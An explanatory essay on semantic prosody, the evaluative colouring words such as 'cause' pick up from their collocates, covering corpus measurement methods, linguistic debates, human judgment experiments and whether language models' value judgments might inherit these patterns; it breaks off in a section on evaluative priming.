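# Semantic Prosody in Training Data and the Value Judgments of Language Models

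## What is semantic prosody, and why might it affect a model's judgments?

Semantic prosody is the positive or negative colouring that a word or phrase takes on from the words it usually appears with. The standard example is the English verb "cause". People who rate single words on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant) give it an average of about 5.1, which is nearly neutral. But in a large collection of American English, the ten words that most often follow it are death, problems, damage, pain, cancer, trouble, concern, disease, effect and harm (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022, *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*). "Restore" has a positive prosody. Raters give it 5.9, a little above the midpoint, and it mostly appears with words such as order, confidence and health.

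Language models learn from enormous amounts of this sort of writing. If "cause" appears near words for misery often enough, a model might come to judge whatever somebody "caused" as slightly worse than the facts warrant. Several separate conditions must hold for this to happen.

A corpus is a body of text that someone can search and count. Linguists design theirs as a sample of a language or of a type of text (Stubbs 2004, *Language Corpora*). The text used to train a language model is a corpus in a looser sense, since much of it comes from the web, and Stubbs thinks it is impossible to characterise the web's overall range of texts. A collocate is a word that appears near another word more often than chance would predict, as "clear" does near "crystal". Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, usually measured by averaging human ratings like the ones above. A word's collocate valence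 is the average valence of its collocates, which can differ from the word's own valence.

A word is prosodic if it is neutral in itself but appears mostly with pleasant words or mostly with unpleasant ones, as "cause" does. "Kill" does not qualify. It appears with unpleasant words ("pests", "enemies"), but people also dislike the word itself, so nobody could tell whether an effect came from the word or from those around it. In a later review, Hauser and Schwarz (2023) made a rough search of 13,772 English words and flagged 307 whose surrounding words were clearly pleasant or unpleasant and did not match the word's own rating.

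A word's prosody comes from the words that usually appear near it, so it can be the opposite of what a particular sentence expresses. The review gives the example of "lack", which has positive prosody because the things people lack, such as skills, power and resources, are usually desirable. "He lacks skill" is still a criticism.

### From "set in" to a name

The idea came from dictionary-making. In 1987 John Sinclair, the linguist behind the COBUILD dictionaries, observed that the subjects of the phrasal verb "set in" generally "refer to unpleasant states of affairs". Rot and despair set in, for example. According to *Semantic prosody for the 21st Century* (Louw and Chateau, 2010), the term "semantic prosody" first appeared in print in a 1993 paper by Bill Louw, who credited it to Sinclair and dated it to a conversation in 1988. In speech, prosody means stress and intonation, where the sound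 of a vowel can depend on the sounds around it. Sinclair and Louw applied this idea to meanings.

Louw himself was interested in irony. One of his examples is a speaker who described fifteen links with British institutions as "symptomatic of the University of Zimbabwe" and its high reputation. "Symptomatic of" normally introduces something bad, and Louw took the clash as a sign that the speaker really thought the university needed help. Bednarek (2008), in *Semantic preference and semantic prosody re-examined*, accepts that such clashes can show what a speaker really thinks, but shows that they often don't. For example, "totally" also tends to go with bad things, but a blurb that calls Walt Whitman's style "totally modern" is simply praising it.

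Linguists have never fully agreed on what "semantic prosody" means. The most quoted definition is Louw's "consistent aura of meaning", but Philip, in *Why prosodies aren't always present*, reports that Louw regrets its popularity, partly because it encouraged people to treat prosody as simply positive or negative. Sinclair meant something richer, close to a speaker's reason for choosing a phrase at all. For him, the prosody of "the naked eye" is difficulty, and that of "my place" is an informal invitation. Bednarek would use two terms, "semantic preference" for a tendency to appear near good or bad words and "semantic prosody" for the attitude a phrase expresses. Hauser and Schwarz use the positive-or-negative sense in their experiments, as do the researchers who borrowed their words to test language models, so that sense is the relevant one here. It leaves out some of what Sinclair meant,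 though, and Bednarek's distinction is still needed.

### What a language model takes from text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, consists of practice at this. As *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate such models, defines it, the aim is to maximise the probability of each next token given what precedes it. For a text made of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to push up the sum

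log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

Collocations directly affect that sum. Suppose "caused" occurs a thousand times, followed by "damage" fifty times and "delight" once. A model that could see only the word "caused" would score best by giving "damage" a probability of 5% and "delight" 0.1%. So a model learns which words tend to occur together by learning to predict the next word, even if nobody intends it to.

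Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide, shows one treating an instruction as a passage to complete. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good answers, still by next-token prediction. People then compare answers, and the developers train a reward model on those comparisons to score an answer by how much people would be likely to prefer it. The developers use these scores to train the assistant further. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on post-training, describes the reward model as a small network "trained to predict human taste". Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

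Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with whatever leanings that model acquired in pretraining, before it is trained on any human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. The Gemma ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama ones favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success". The gap persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and they traced it to the underlying pretrained models. The experiment did not examine semantic prosody specifically, but it shows that a leaning from pretraining can affect the scores used to train an assistant.

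### Three claims that people run together

"Models absorb values from patterns of words" sounds like one claim. It is at least three:

1. The corpus has the pattern: a neutral word in it keeps mostly good or mostly bad company.
2. The model has learned the pattern.
3. The model's value judgments depend on the pattern, a value judgment being a verdict that something is good, bad, better or worse, whether the model states it or shows it in a choice.

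Even the claim about the corpus is less certain than the example of "cause" suggests, because prosody varies with the kind of text. In general English, people undergo things they would rather avoid, such as a stringent medical examination. But Stubbs notes that in scientific English "undergo" can be neutral, as when larvae undergo a cycle of twelve stages. Bednarek cites a similar example, in which "responsibility for" goes with bombings and murders in a general corpus but with budgets and decisions in a business one. Louw and Chateau checked "cause" itself and found that the nouns around it were still as negative in the academic part of the American corpus. In about a million tokens of student writing in science and engineering, "error", "problems" and "damage" still appeared, but so did "flow", "pressure", "field" and "magnetic". The prosody in a model's training data therefore depends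 on the mix of texts its developers used, and a count from another corpus is only a guess at it.

Even if the pattern is in the training data, being good at prediction can keep a model from learning it in the form a linguist would count. The formula above conditions on all the preceding text, not only the last word. A model can therefore give "cancer" a high probability after a sentence about smoking, and "a current" after one about magnets, without storing any general evaluative association for "cause". Bednarek's analysis of "short-sighted" supports the same point. The word occurs with eyes, glasses and blinking in its literal sense, and with "selfish" and "irresponsible" in its metaphorical sense. An automatic count combines the two senses, so a model that separates them has learned something more accurate than the count.

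The larger gap is between learning the pattern and judging by it. A model that assigns a high probability to a negative word after "the new policy caused" has correctly learned how English speakers use "caused", but its prediction doesn't express disapproval of the policy or anything else. Verbs like "alleviate", "heal" and "soothe" show the difference clearly because they usually appear with words for pain and suffering. A competent model has to predict "suffering" after "alleviate", but if it judged words by the words around them, it would have to condemn relief. Bednarek uses such verbs, along with "tackle", to argue that appearing with negative words does not by itself give a word a negative meaning.

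One of them also complicates the experiments. Hauser and Schwarz chose four words with negative prosody, including "ease". Bednarek quotes the linguist Alan Partington using the same verb as his example of a favourable word in unfavourable company. Both descriptions are correct because they describe different things, but a model that rates "ease" negatively would be following the words around it, while a model that rates it positively would be following its meaning. "Cause" does not separate the influence of meaning from that of neighbouring words as sharply.

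There is some direct evidence that prediction and preference are distinct in models. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found that the preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones was small or near zero in base models, even though they could already predict text well. The preference emerged in post-training. I would be cautious about applying this result to semantic prosody, because the preference concerns whole tasks rather than single words. Nguyen also found that once the preference exists, it changes what the model predicts the user will write, so the two are not fully independent.

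Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar split for prosodic words themselves. Four models gave the positive and negative prosodic words valence ratings that did not differ significantly. But when the models had to attach one of two prosodic words to each item in a list of plainly pleasant and unpleasant words, the pairings tended to follow the words' prosody. The models seem to associate prosodic words with pleasant or unpleasant things without rating the words accordingly, although with only eight prosodic words, the rating comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

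The main reason to expect a model's judgments to depend on prosody is that human judgments seem to, and models learn from what people write. In an experiment that Hauser and Schwarz describe in their review, 72.9% of readers thought an invented medical outcome was bad when a substance "causes" it, compared with 48.5% when it "produces" it. But this may be a reasonable inference. If a reader or a model knows only that someone chose the word "causes" for an outcome, it is sensible to guess that the outcome is bad, because English speakers tend to use that word for bad outcomes. The effect is worrying when the choice of verb still changes the judgment of a reader or model that already knows the facts.

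### In what sense the source is hidden

If a model disapproves of nuclear power because many people in its corpus wrote that nuclear power is wrong, someone can find those sentences, count them, dispute them or remove them. Semantic prosody cannot be traced to sentences that state an opinion. "Smoking causes cancer" and "the flood caused damage" are ordinary true statements, and neither says that causing things is bad. The negative colouring of "cause" comes from how often the word appears with bad outcomes across thousands of such sentences.

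Hauser and Schwarz note that people seldom report these associations when asked what a prosodic word means, and a person may know that good things have causes too. Louw held that linguists should find prosodies by computer, not by intuition. *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (2025) distinguishes prosody, which takes corpus data to identify, from ordinary connotations, which people pick up in daily life. Bednarek argues that if the attitude lies beyond a speaker's intuition, a list of collocates cannot confirm that the word carries it, so linguists need another kind of evidence.

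It is easy to overstate how hidden semantic prosodies are. Battistella, in *Semantic prosody*, observes that dictionaries tend to leave them out, but Louw and Chateau found one in the corpus-based Macmillan dictionary, which defines "cause" as making something happen, "usually something bad". Introspection and searches for offending sentences miss the pattern, but anyone with a searchable corpus can find it in minutes by counting which words occur together.

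Stereotypes about social groups resemble semantic prosody more closely than stated opinions do, because they too show up in which words appear together. Words for women appear more in family contexts, and words for men more in scientific ones. But people also hold and state beliefs about these groups, and those beliefs could produce both the skewed text and the biased attitude. A match between the two would then not show that the text had shaped the attitude. Hauser and Schwarz avoided this problem by studying words with semantic prosody, such as "cause", which raters do not regard as a bad word.

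Developers train assistants to avoid stereotypes, but Apsel and Jones think that probably nobody has trained one to avoid prosodic associations. When they turned on step-by-step reasoning, stereotype scores fell sharply in the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested, while prosodic associations did not change significantly in any model. They suggest that reasoning brings in values explicitly taught in training, but this is a conjecture because they could not examine the internals of most of the models.

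## How is a word's prosody measured in a corpus?

To measure the prosody of a word such as "cause", a researcher chooses a corpus, reads a sample of the word's occurrences, and decides how close another word must be to count as a neighbour. The researcher then picks out the neighbours that occur more often than chance would predict, looks up how pleasant people find each one, and averages those ratings to get the word's collocate valence. Choices made at nearly every step can change the result.

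### Choosing a corpus and reading it

The corpus matters because a word's prosody can differ, or even reverse, between kinds of text. Bednarek cites a finding that "erupted" has a negative prosody in hard news and a positive one in sports reports. A newspaper corpus that mixes the two would give an average that fits neither. "Cause" is steadier, at least across large general corpora. The list of nouns after "cause" in the first section came from American English. In their 2023 review, Hauser and Schwarz give the ten most frequent collocates from a corpus of English web pages from around the world, and eight of them are also on that list.

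The researcher also has to decide what to search for. A search for the string "cause" returns both "a worthy cause" and "cause an accident", though the noun and the verb have quite different neighbours. In newspapers, the verb "erupt" appears with human events and the noun "eruption" with volcanoes. Grammar can matter even within one part of speech. In Bednarek's examples, "the sheer … of" appears with words for size or force, while "through sheer …" appears with words for persistence, such as "determination".

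The traditional next step is to read a concordance, a list of a search term's occurrences, each with some of the surrounding text. Polizzi, Bernardini and Ferraresi (2024), in *Evaluation in a cross-linguistic perspective*, did this for three English expressions for getting someone to act and three German equivalents. They drew 100 random lines for each expression from two web corpora of nearly 900 million words each. Polizzi then marked each usable line as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. "Encourage someone to" was favourable in 72 of 98 lines. "Induce someone to" was unfavourable in 52 of 99, while "jemanden dazu bringen", its German equivalent in dictionaries, was neutral in 52 of 99.

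They describe "induce" as overwhelmingly unfavourable, but only 52 of the 99 lines were, and a sample of that size can easily miss the true proportion by ten points. Only one person marked the lines, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. Reading the lines did show that "encourage" tended to become unfavourable when a circumstance rather than a person did the encouraging, as when regulations encourage small banks to take up riskier business. A list of neighbouring words would have hidden this pattern.

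Analysts also disagree about which neighbours are "good" and which are "bad". Stubbs thought many people would read collocates of "intellectuals" such as "activists", "leftwing" and "students" negatively, but Bednarek points out that others would read them positively. Dilts and Newman (2006), in *A note on quantifying “good” and “bad” prosodies*, complained that linguists were making such judgments without stating any criteria. The numerical methods below replace the analyst's opinion with ratings from other people, collected earlier for other purposes.

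### Counting the neighbours

A window is the stretch of text around a word in which other words count as its neighbours. The effect usually comes after the verb "cause", so Hauser and Schwarz counted the four words to the right. For "set in", that window would miss words such as "rot" or "despair", which come before the verb. It also misses "damage" in "the damage caused by the storm".

Counting alone is not enough, because the most frequent neighbour of almost any English word is "the". The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

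PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of finding each word, and P(x, y) is the probability of finding them together.

In an invented corpus of 100 million words, "cause" occurs 20,000 times and "damage" 10,000 times, so one word in every 10,000 is "damage". With a window of four words to the right, the 20,000 occurrences of "cause" give 80,000 positions where "damage" could appear. If the two words were unrelated, "damage" would be expected to fill 8 of those positions. If the real count is 400, that is 50 times the expected number, and log₂ 50 is about 5.6.

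A PMI of 0 means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often. Each additional point doubles how often they occur together relative to chance, so a PMI of 3 means eight times as often. In the example, 64 joint occurrences would give a PMI of 3.

The calculation above allowed for the four positions after each "cause", but some software may not. A program that left them out would give an expected count of 2 joint occurrences instead of 8, and a PMI of 7.6 for the same text. A PMI cut-off of 3 is therefore stricter in programs that allow for the four positions.

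PMI can also give rare words inflated scores. Suppose a misspelling occurs ten times in the corpus, and one of those is just after "cause" by accident. The expected number is 0.008, so this single occurrence gives a PMI of about 7, higher than that of "damage". By contrast, very common words get low scores even when their counts are well above the expected number. If "the" makes up 5% of the corpus, the expected number in the window is 4,000, and even 6,000 occurrences would give a PMI of only 0.6.

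Hauser and Schwarz dealt with both problems by combining PMI with plain frequency. They filtered out overly common words, kept collocates with mutual information (another name for PMI here) above 3, and took the 100 most common that remained.

### From collocates to a score

The next step is to give each collocate a rating. Hauser and Schwarz took these from published norms on the same 1-to-9 scale as before. They averaged the ratings and gave more weight to the collocates that occurred more often:

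collocate valence = Σ (fᵢ × vᵢ) / Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ is how often collocate i occurs in the window and vᵢ is its rating. To continue the invented example, suppose "cause" had only three collocates: "damage" (400 times, rated 2.5), "concern" (200 times, rated 4) and "change" (100 times, rated 6). The weighted average is 2,400 / 700, or about 3.4. Without the weights it would be 4.2, because one fairly rare pleasant word would count as much as "damage".

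They applied this to words that earlier linguists had discussed, and kept eight. "Gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide" had an average collocate valence of 6.10, while "cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle" averaged 3.90. A separate check using word embeddings gave the same direction for both groups. The average of 3.90 describes the four negative words only loosely, because they varied far more than the positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1.09 against 0.16.

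A clean comparison requires two groups of words that differ in their collocates but not in how people rate the words themselves. Hauser and Schwarz report that the difference in the words' own ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but with only eight words, that is weak evidence that there was no difference. Their test statistics correspond to a correlation of about 0.61 between a word's group and its own rating, compared with 0.85 between its group and its collocate valence. As a safeguard, they added control words with the same ratings as the prosodic words but without the lopsided collocates. If the small difference in ratings were producing an effect, the control words should produce it too.

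Hauser and Schwarz later used a different rule and counted 307 candidates among 13,772 words, about 2%. A word qualified if the average valence of its collocates was at least 10% of the scale's points away from both the neutral midpoint and the word's own rating. On a nine-point scale, that distance is about 0.9 of a point, so the collocate average had to be below about 4.1 or above about 5.9. They offer the count only as a rough estimate.

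The rule does not require the word itself to be neutral, so a very unpleasant word, rated 2, would pass if its collocates averaged 4, though it is not prosodic in the sense used here. The rule can also exclude words that do belong. People rate "restore", the standard example of positive prosody, at 5.9, and its collocate valence is at most about 6.3 based on the figures from the 2022 experiment. That gap is less than half a point, so "restore" would fail unless the later data were very different. The true number of prosodic words could therefore be higher or lower than 307.

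### Scoring a word against praise and criticism

There is a shorter route that does not need ratings for every collocate. Turney and Littman, in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, chose seven words that almost always express praise (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and seven that almost always express criticism (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior). A word's score is the sum of its PMI with the first seven minus the sum of its PMI with the second seven:

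score(w) = Σ PMI(w, praise word) − Σ PMI(w, criticism word)

A positive score means the word tends to occur near praise. They took their counts from the AltaVista search engine, which could find pages where two words appeared within ten words of each other, in either order. AltaVista indexed about 350 million English pages, which they estimated to contain at least 100 billion words.

They tested the method on 3,596 words from a hand-labelled list, and it matched the list's labels for 82.8% of them. When it classified only the half of the words with the strongest scores, agreement rose above 95%. But the method needs a lot of text. On a corpus of 10 million words it was right about 61% of the time, only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by labelling every word negative.

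The best window size also depended on the size of the corpus. Turney and Littman explain that words close together are more likely to be related, but that a wide window includes more pairs and so gives steadier counts. A window of at least 100 words worked best with the small corpus, but with the whole web, a ten-word window did better than matching anywhere on the page.

Accuracy fell sharply when Turney and Littman replaced each of the fourteen words with one of similar frequency that had the same label in the hand-made list. For instance, they replaced "good" with "right" and "wrong" with "capital". "Capital" is negative in "capital offense" but not in most other phrases, so a word's appearance near it is very weak evidence that the word is negative.

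The main limit of the 82.8% figure for prosody is that every word tested had already been labelled positive or negative. The result shows that words of praise tend to occur near each other, as do words of criticism, but not that the method is accurate for a word like "cause". There is no obvious way to test that, because human raters call "cause" neutral. Researchers can, however, check whether different methods agree. Hauser and Schwarz mention a Twitter word list that scores words by the emoticons in the same tweets, and "cause" appeared far more often with negative emoticons.

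Dilts and Newman built a similar measure for nouns, using pairs of opposite adjectives such as good and bad or kind and cruel. Psychologists in the 1950s had measured how closely each pair matches people's sense of good and bad. For each pair, Dilts and Newman's measure identifies which adjective occurs more often with the noun, after adjusting for how common each adjective is.

Their worked example is "analogy". The British National Corpus has eight cases of "good analogy" and two of "bad analogy". "Good" is about five times as common as "bad" overall but only four times as common before "analogy", so "bad" counts as more strongly attracted to the noun. "False" is also more strongly attracted than "true", and "cruel" more than "kind". The total score is −1.55, which makes "analogy" a mildly negative noun. But a third of that score comes from a single occurrence of "cruel analogy", compared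 with none of "kind analogy".

The results for the whole corpus were odder, with "support", "government" and "home" as the most positive nouns, "joke" and "grin" as the most negative, and "laughter" close behind. Dilts and Newman then looked at all the adjectives attached to these nouns, found "cruel", "sick" and "macabre" jokes and "raucous" and "mocking" laughter, and concluded that the negative prosody is probably real. Another explanation is that people seldom describe laughter unless it is unusual. In that case the adjectives would reflect what writers find worth mentioning, and ordinary laughter would still be pleasant.

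### Good acts with bad collocates

None of these scores reflects how a word relates to its neighbours. "The drug causes pain" and "the drug eases pain" each add one "pain" to the verb's count, although the first reports a harm and the second a benefit. "Ease" and "alleviate" therefore score as negative, and "lack" scores as positive.

These errors depend on the verb's meaning. "Cause" and "provide" mean that something comes about, so the outcome usually has the same value as the collocate. "Ease", "alleviate" and "cure" mean that something goes away, and "lack" means that it is absent, so the value of the whole sentence is usually the reverse of the collocate's. A score that took this into account would need information about what each verb does to its object, which a list of collocates doesn't contain. Partington makes the same point in the passage on "ease" that Bednarek quotes, where he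 says that a word does not take on the value of its collocates if it stands in "opposition or detraction" to them.

Hand-made word lists can also have this problem. The list Turney and Littman used as their answer key includes "abate" and "abolish" among its negative words, though people are usually glad when a storm abates.

Sometimes whether a word is favourable depends on the topic. Turney and Littman point out that "unpredictable" is a criticism of a car's steering but can be a compliment to a film's plot. The word means the same thing in both phrases, so separating its dictionary senses would not help. They suggest scoring phrases as well as single words. Polizzi and colleagues found a German verb whose prosody was clear only from reading the corpus lines. "Anspornen", to spur someone on, was favourable in 81 of 98 lines, but some of those lines were about people whom difficult demands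 or persecution had spurred on. Anyone who saw only the words for demands and protest might have concluded that the verb was unfavourable.

In Bednarek's terms, "ease" has a negative semantic preference and probably a positive semantic prosody. Collocate valence measures only the semantic preference.

### What the linguists disagree about

Linguists broadly accept that "cause" appears near words for harm. They disagree about what follows from it.

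In Louw's definition, collocates have "imbued" a word with their meaning, which suggests that the word itself becomes positive or negative. Stubbs made a similar claim about "cause" in 1995. Bednarek quotes him as saying that the verb was close to having negative connotations even out of context. On this view prosody is a kind of slow language change, and there is some historical evidence for it. The negative prosody of "cause" emerged after the Early Modern period, though it seems to belong to particular constructions more than to the word alone.

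In *Semantic prosody, semantic transfer and semantic change*, Russnes (2024) traced "fabric", "fabricate" and "fabrication" from the late fifteenth century to the late twentieth. Their prosody changed as new senses appeared, and he thinks meaning carried over from the collocates may have caused the new senses. But a new sense would also bring new collocates, so we can't tell from the timing alone which came first.

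For Sinclair, prosody belonged to the whole phrase and the speaker's reason for choosing it, and Philip explains how Sinclair found such reasons in a corpus. He inferred a prosody of difficulty for "the naked eye" from a mixture of grammar and vocabulary: "can" and "could", "barely" and "rarely", "faint" and "small". For the verb "brook", as in "will brook no dissent", he settled on something like a reported threat by someone in authority, and averaging pleasantness ratings could not have produced either description.

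Philip, like the linguist Susan Hunston, wants separate terms for the two ideas. Philip would use "semantic association" for a good or bad leaning, which can vary from person to person and may have no effect on a given occasion, and keep "semantic prosody" for the function of a phrase. In her terms, Hauser and Schwarz measured semantic association. She also reports that Louw later wrote that the main function of prosody is to express a speaker's attitude, so the rubbing-off view simplifies what he thought.

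Others doubt that the concept is sound. In 2005, Whitsitt counted at least three distinct definitions in use, noted that linguists hardly discussed the differences, and found Louw's arguments unconvincing. He also objected that "alleviate" has not become unpleasant, even though its collocates are. According to Philip, Whitsitt regarded prosody as ordinary connotation spread over several words. Stewart, who wrote the first book devoted to the subject, also asks whether the concept is coherent, and how much the findings depend on analysts' intuitions and on the way a corpus presents its texts.

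The objection about "alleviate" is strong against the simple rubbing-off view but much weaker against the position that John Morley and Alan Partington defended in 2009. They kept the idea that prosody is about good and bad, but defined it as the speaker's evaluative intent and allowed that goodness and badness can, as Polizzi and colleagues quote them, "come in many forms". Partington (2014), in *Evaluative Prosody*, argues that speakers choose words together to express a consistent attitude to what they are talking about. Someone who speaks of "alleviating suffering" is consistently in favour of the relief, so the example fits this account. "Cause" appears with harm because speakers who want to report a harm tend to choose it.

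Philip has a different answer to the sceptics, who stress that prosodies are sometimes missing. She thinks this is to be expected, because when people build a sentence from words in their plain senses, as in much technical writing, the words already express everything needed. Prosody adds most to set phrases, whose meaning cannot be worked out from their parts.

Grabowski and Trklja (2024), in *Unravelling the complexity of semantic prosody*, find that there is still no agreement on how to define or measure prosody. They treat the collocate and discourse approaches as distinct but complementary. That seems reasonable, because a count of collocates is sound evidence about collocates whichever theory is right, and the theories differ over whether it is also evidence about meaning.

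### What each view predicts for a language model

These linguists were writing about people, but their views lead to different expectations for a language model, which reads the whole passage rather than a four-word window. Suppose a researcher gives a model two versions of a detailed report, identical except that one says a policy "produced" certain results and the other says it "caused" them. The researcher then asks whether the policy was good.

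If a word takes on the tone of its collocates, "caused" should make the model's verdict somewhat more negative, even when the report gives the results in full. The effect should be larger for words with more extreme collocates. "Eased" should also make verdicts more negative, because its collocates are unpleasant.

If prosody belongs to the phrase and its purpose, its effect on a model's judgments should depend on the construction. "Caused" might affect them when a vague outcome follows it in ordinary prose, but not when it appears in a physics textbook. "Eased" should make verdicts more favourable, if it has any effect. Collocate valence would then be a poor guide to the model's behaviour, because it pools constructions that the model can distinguish.

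On Partington's account, the word "caused" is a clue to what the writer thinks. A model should rely on that clue when it has little other information, and less as the report supplies more facts. Its effect on the model's judgment should be largest for an invented outcome and close to zero for a familiar one. If a researcher asked the model what the writer thought of the policy, though, the choice of verb could still matter after the facts were clear.

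Whitsitt's scepticism predicts the smallest effect. Once the two verbs match in meaning and connotation, swapping them should change nothing, and any remaining effect would suggest that they were not synonyms. This is hard to refute with a single pair of verbs, since a sceptic can always point to a small difference in meaning between "cause" and "produce". A fairer test would measure whether, across many pairs, collocate valence predicts the size of the effect after accounting for people's ratings of the words themselves. "Ease" and "lack" would be especially useful because their collocates and their meanings have opposite valence.

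## Does the company a word keeps change people's judgments?

It can, at least for a few words and when people have little else to go on. The reason is harder to establish. A verb like "cause" may bring up unpleasant associations that affect readers' judgment, or readers may treat it, often sensibly, as a clue to what the writer thinks.

### Judging something that doesn't exist

*Meaning and the Situated Mind* (Hauser, 2017) describes the first series of experiments. Hauser and Schwarz recruited 405 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some read "Surprisingly, ingestion of the substance causes endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue", and the others read the same sentence with "produces" instead of "causes". Endocrination is an invented word, so nobody could know whether it was desirable. In this experiment, mentioned in the first section, 72.9% of those who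 read "causes" called the outcome bad, compared with 48.5% of those who read "produces".

A repeat with 1,177 new participants gave a smaller gap, 61.4% against 47.9%. This time only a third of them read about endocrination. The rest read about gall bladder infections or shrinking tumours, and for them the verb made almost no difference. About 99% called the infections bad with either verb, and at most 3% called the shrinking tumours bad. Participants could only answer "good" or "bad", so a slight change in how bad an infection seemed would not have shown up.

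The comparison depends on "cause" and "produce" meaning the same thing. In a pilot study, 38 of 40 people accepted one as a substitute for the other, and their definitions of the two were equally neutral. Hauser acknowledges that one published set of ratings puts "cause" slightly below "produce".

The verb had a much larger effect in a political example. Hauser and his colleague told 601 people that a legislator's bill had either "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. Participants who read "caused" guessed that the families would rate the bill 3.0 on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like), while those who read "produced" guessed 5.3. The "caused" group also thought the legislator was less likely to be re-elected (3.4 against 5.3, again out of 7).

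But "work" is ambiguous. It sounds like jobs when a law "produces" it and like paperwork when a law "causes" it, and Hauser explains the result in much this way. Participants may have imagined two different laws and judged each one sensibly. If so, the verb changed what they thought the law did, and the study does not show that it would change their opinion of a law whose effects they knew.

Later experiments, which Hauser and Schwarz summarise in their review, found smaller effects with other words:

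- 651 people read that a man called Daniel had come back either "utterly" or "totally" changed. "Utterly" has negative prosody. A combined score for his warmth, his competence and whether the change was good came out 0.21 lower with "utterly", on a standardised scale.
- 607 people rated a slogan for a fictional bank, "we lend more than money" or "we loan more than money". "Lend" has positive prosody. It scored 3.21 out of 5, against 2.99 for "loan", and people expected slightly warmer customer service from the bank that used it.
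- Single heterosexual women looked at men's profiles from the dating app Tinder. They reported more interest in men whose profiles contained words with positive prosody than in men whose profiles used plain synonyms, and less interest when the words had negative prosody.

The women in the dating study reported what they would do, which is weaker evidence about real-world decisions than whom they actually contacted. The review still presents the study as evidence about such decisions.

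### What people expect to come next

In one experiment, Hauser and Schwarz also asked 184 participants to complete fragments such as "The new supervisor caused…" and then rate their own endings from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). When the subject's intentions were unclear, endings after "caused" averaged 2.8 and endings after "produced" averaged 5.3. The gap was much smaller when the subject was plainly well-meaning, such as aid workers (5.1 against 5.6), or plainly malicious, such as terrorists (1.7 against 2.4).

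Participants were asked to write the word or phrase they would expect to come next, which is close to what a language model does in pretraining. Their endings, like a model's predictions, need not express disapproval. The largest effects in the series came from these completion tasks, so those effects are a poor guide to how much prosody changes people's judgments.

Another completion experiment tested nine word pairs on 100 people. Seven pairs showed the expected difference, including "restore" against "bring back" and "commit" against "engage in". The other two pairs, "arouse" against "evoke" and "lack" against "do not have", did not. Hauser suggests that "arouse" may be too rare to have built up a strong association, and that the unpleasantness of lacking things may have cancelled out the positive prosody of "lack".

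The result for "lack" is weak evidence either way, because "do not have" is a poor comparison. People usually mention not having something when they would like to have it, so they tend to finish "many countries do not have…" and "many countries lack…" with the same things, such as clean water. The two phrases could easily give the same result even if prosody had a strong effect.

The completion data also showed that "cause" and "produce" differ in meaning. Participants thought people had intended the outcomes they "produced" more than those they "caused" (5.85 against 4.66 on a seven-point scale). Since people mostly intend good things, this alone might make produced outcomes seem better. However, the difference between the verbs remained after a statistical adjustment for intention. Hauser and Schwarz also reasoned that if intention were the explanation, malicious people should produce worse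 things than they cause. Participants instead wrote that malicious people caused worse things than they produced.

So intention cannot explain the whole effect, but it may explain part of it. The gap in perceived intention was widest for neutral subjects, at 2.1 points, against 0.9 for well-meaning subjects and 0.5 for malicious ones. Neutral subjects also had by far the widest gap in how pleasant the endings were. A sceptic like Whitsitt could fairly say that "cause" and "produce" were never exact synonyms.

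### A clue to what the writer thinks

Hauser and Schwarz themselves raise the rival explanation from the first section, that readers sensibly infer something bad from the writer's choice of "cause". Some invented figures show how strong that inference could be. Suppose that half of all unfamiliar medical outcomes are bad, and that writers use "causes" for 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. A reader who sees "causes" should then calculate:

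P(bad | "causes") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A reader who called endocrination bad on this basis would be right three times out of four. The same reasoning predicts almost no effect when the outcome is familiar. Someone who is 99% sure that shrinking tumours are good should still be about 97% sure after reading "causes".

This explanation fits the results of the second endocrination experiment well, but so does Hauser's own, in which the verb brings unpleasant associations to mind and these matter more when a reader has little other information. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell readers that a coin toss had decided the verb. Sensible readers should then stop inferring anything about the writer from the verb, but its associations should still affect their judgments. None of these experiments included that condition.

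The bank slogan comes closest to separating them, because a bank wants its slogan to sound good whichever verb it picks. The choice therefore reveals little about the bank's attitude to lending. The difference in ratings was only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and it may instead arise because some people consider "loan" poor style as a verb.

### Reactions before there is time to reason

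Evaluative priming is a reaction-time task that tests people's responses to words without involving a writer. A word, the prime, appears briefly on a screen. Then a second word or a picture, the target, replaces it, and the participant presses one key if the target is pleasant and another if it is unpleasant. People respond faster when the prime and target are both pleasant or both unpleasant. For example, they classify "happiness" as pleasant more quickly after "love" than after "hate". If a supposedly neutral prime also speeds up responses to unpleasant targets, people presumably associate it with unpleasant things.

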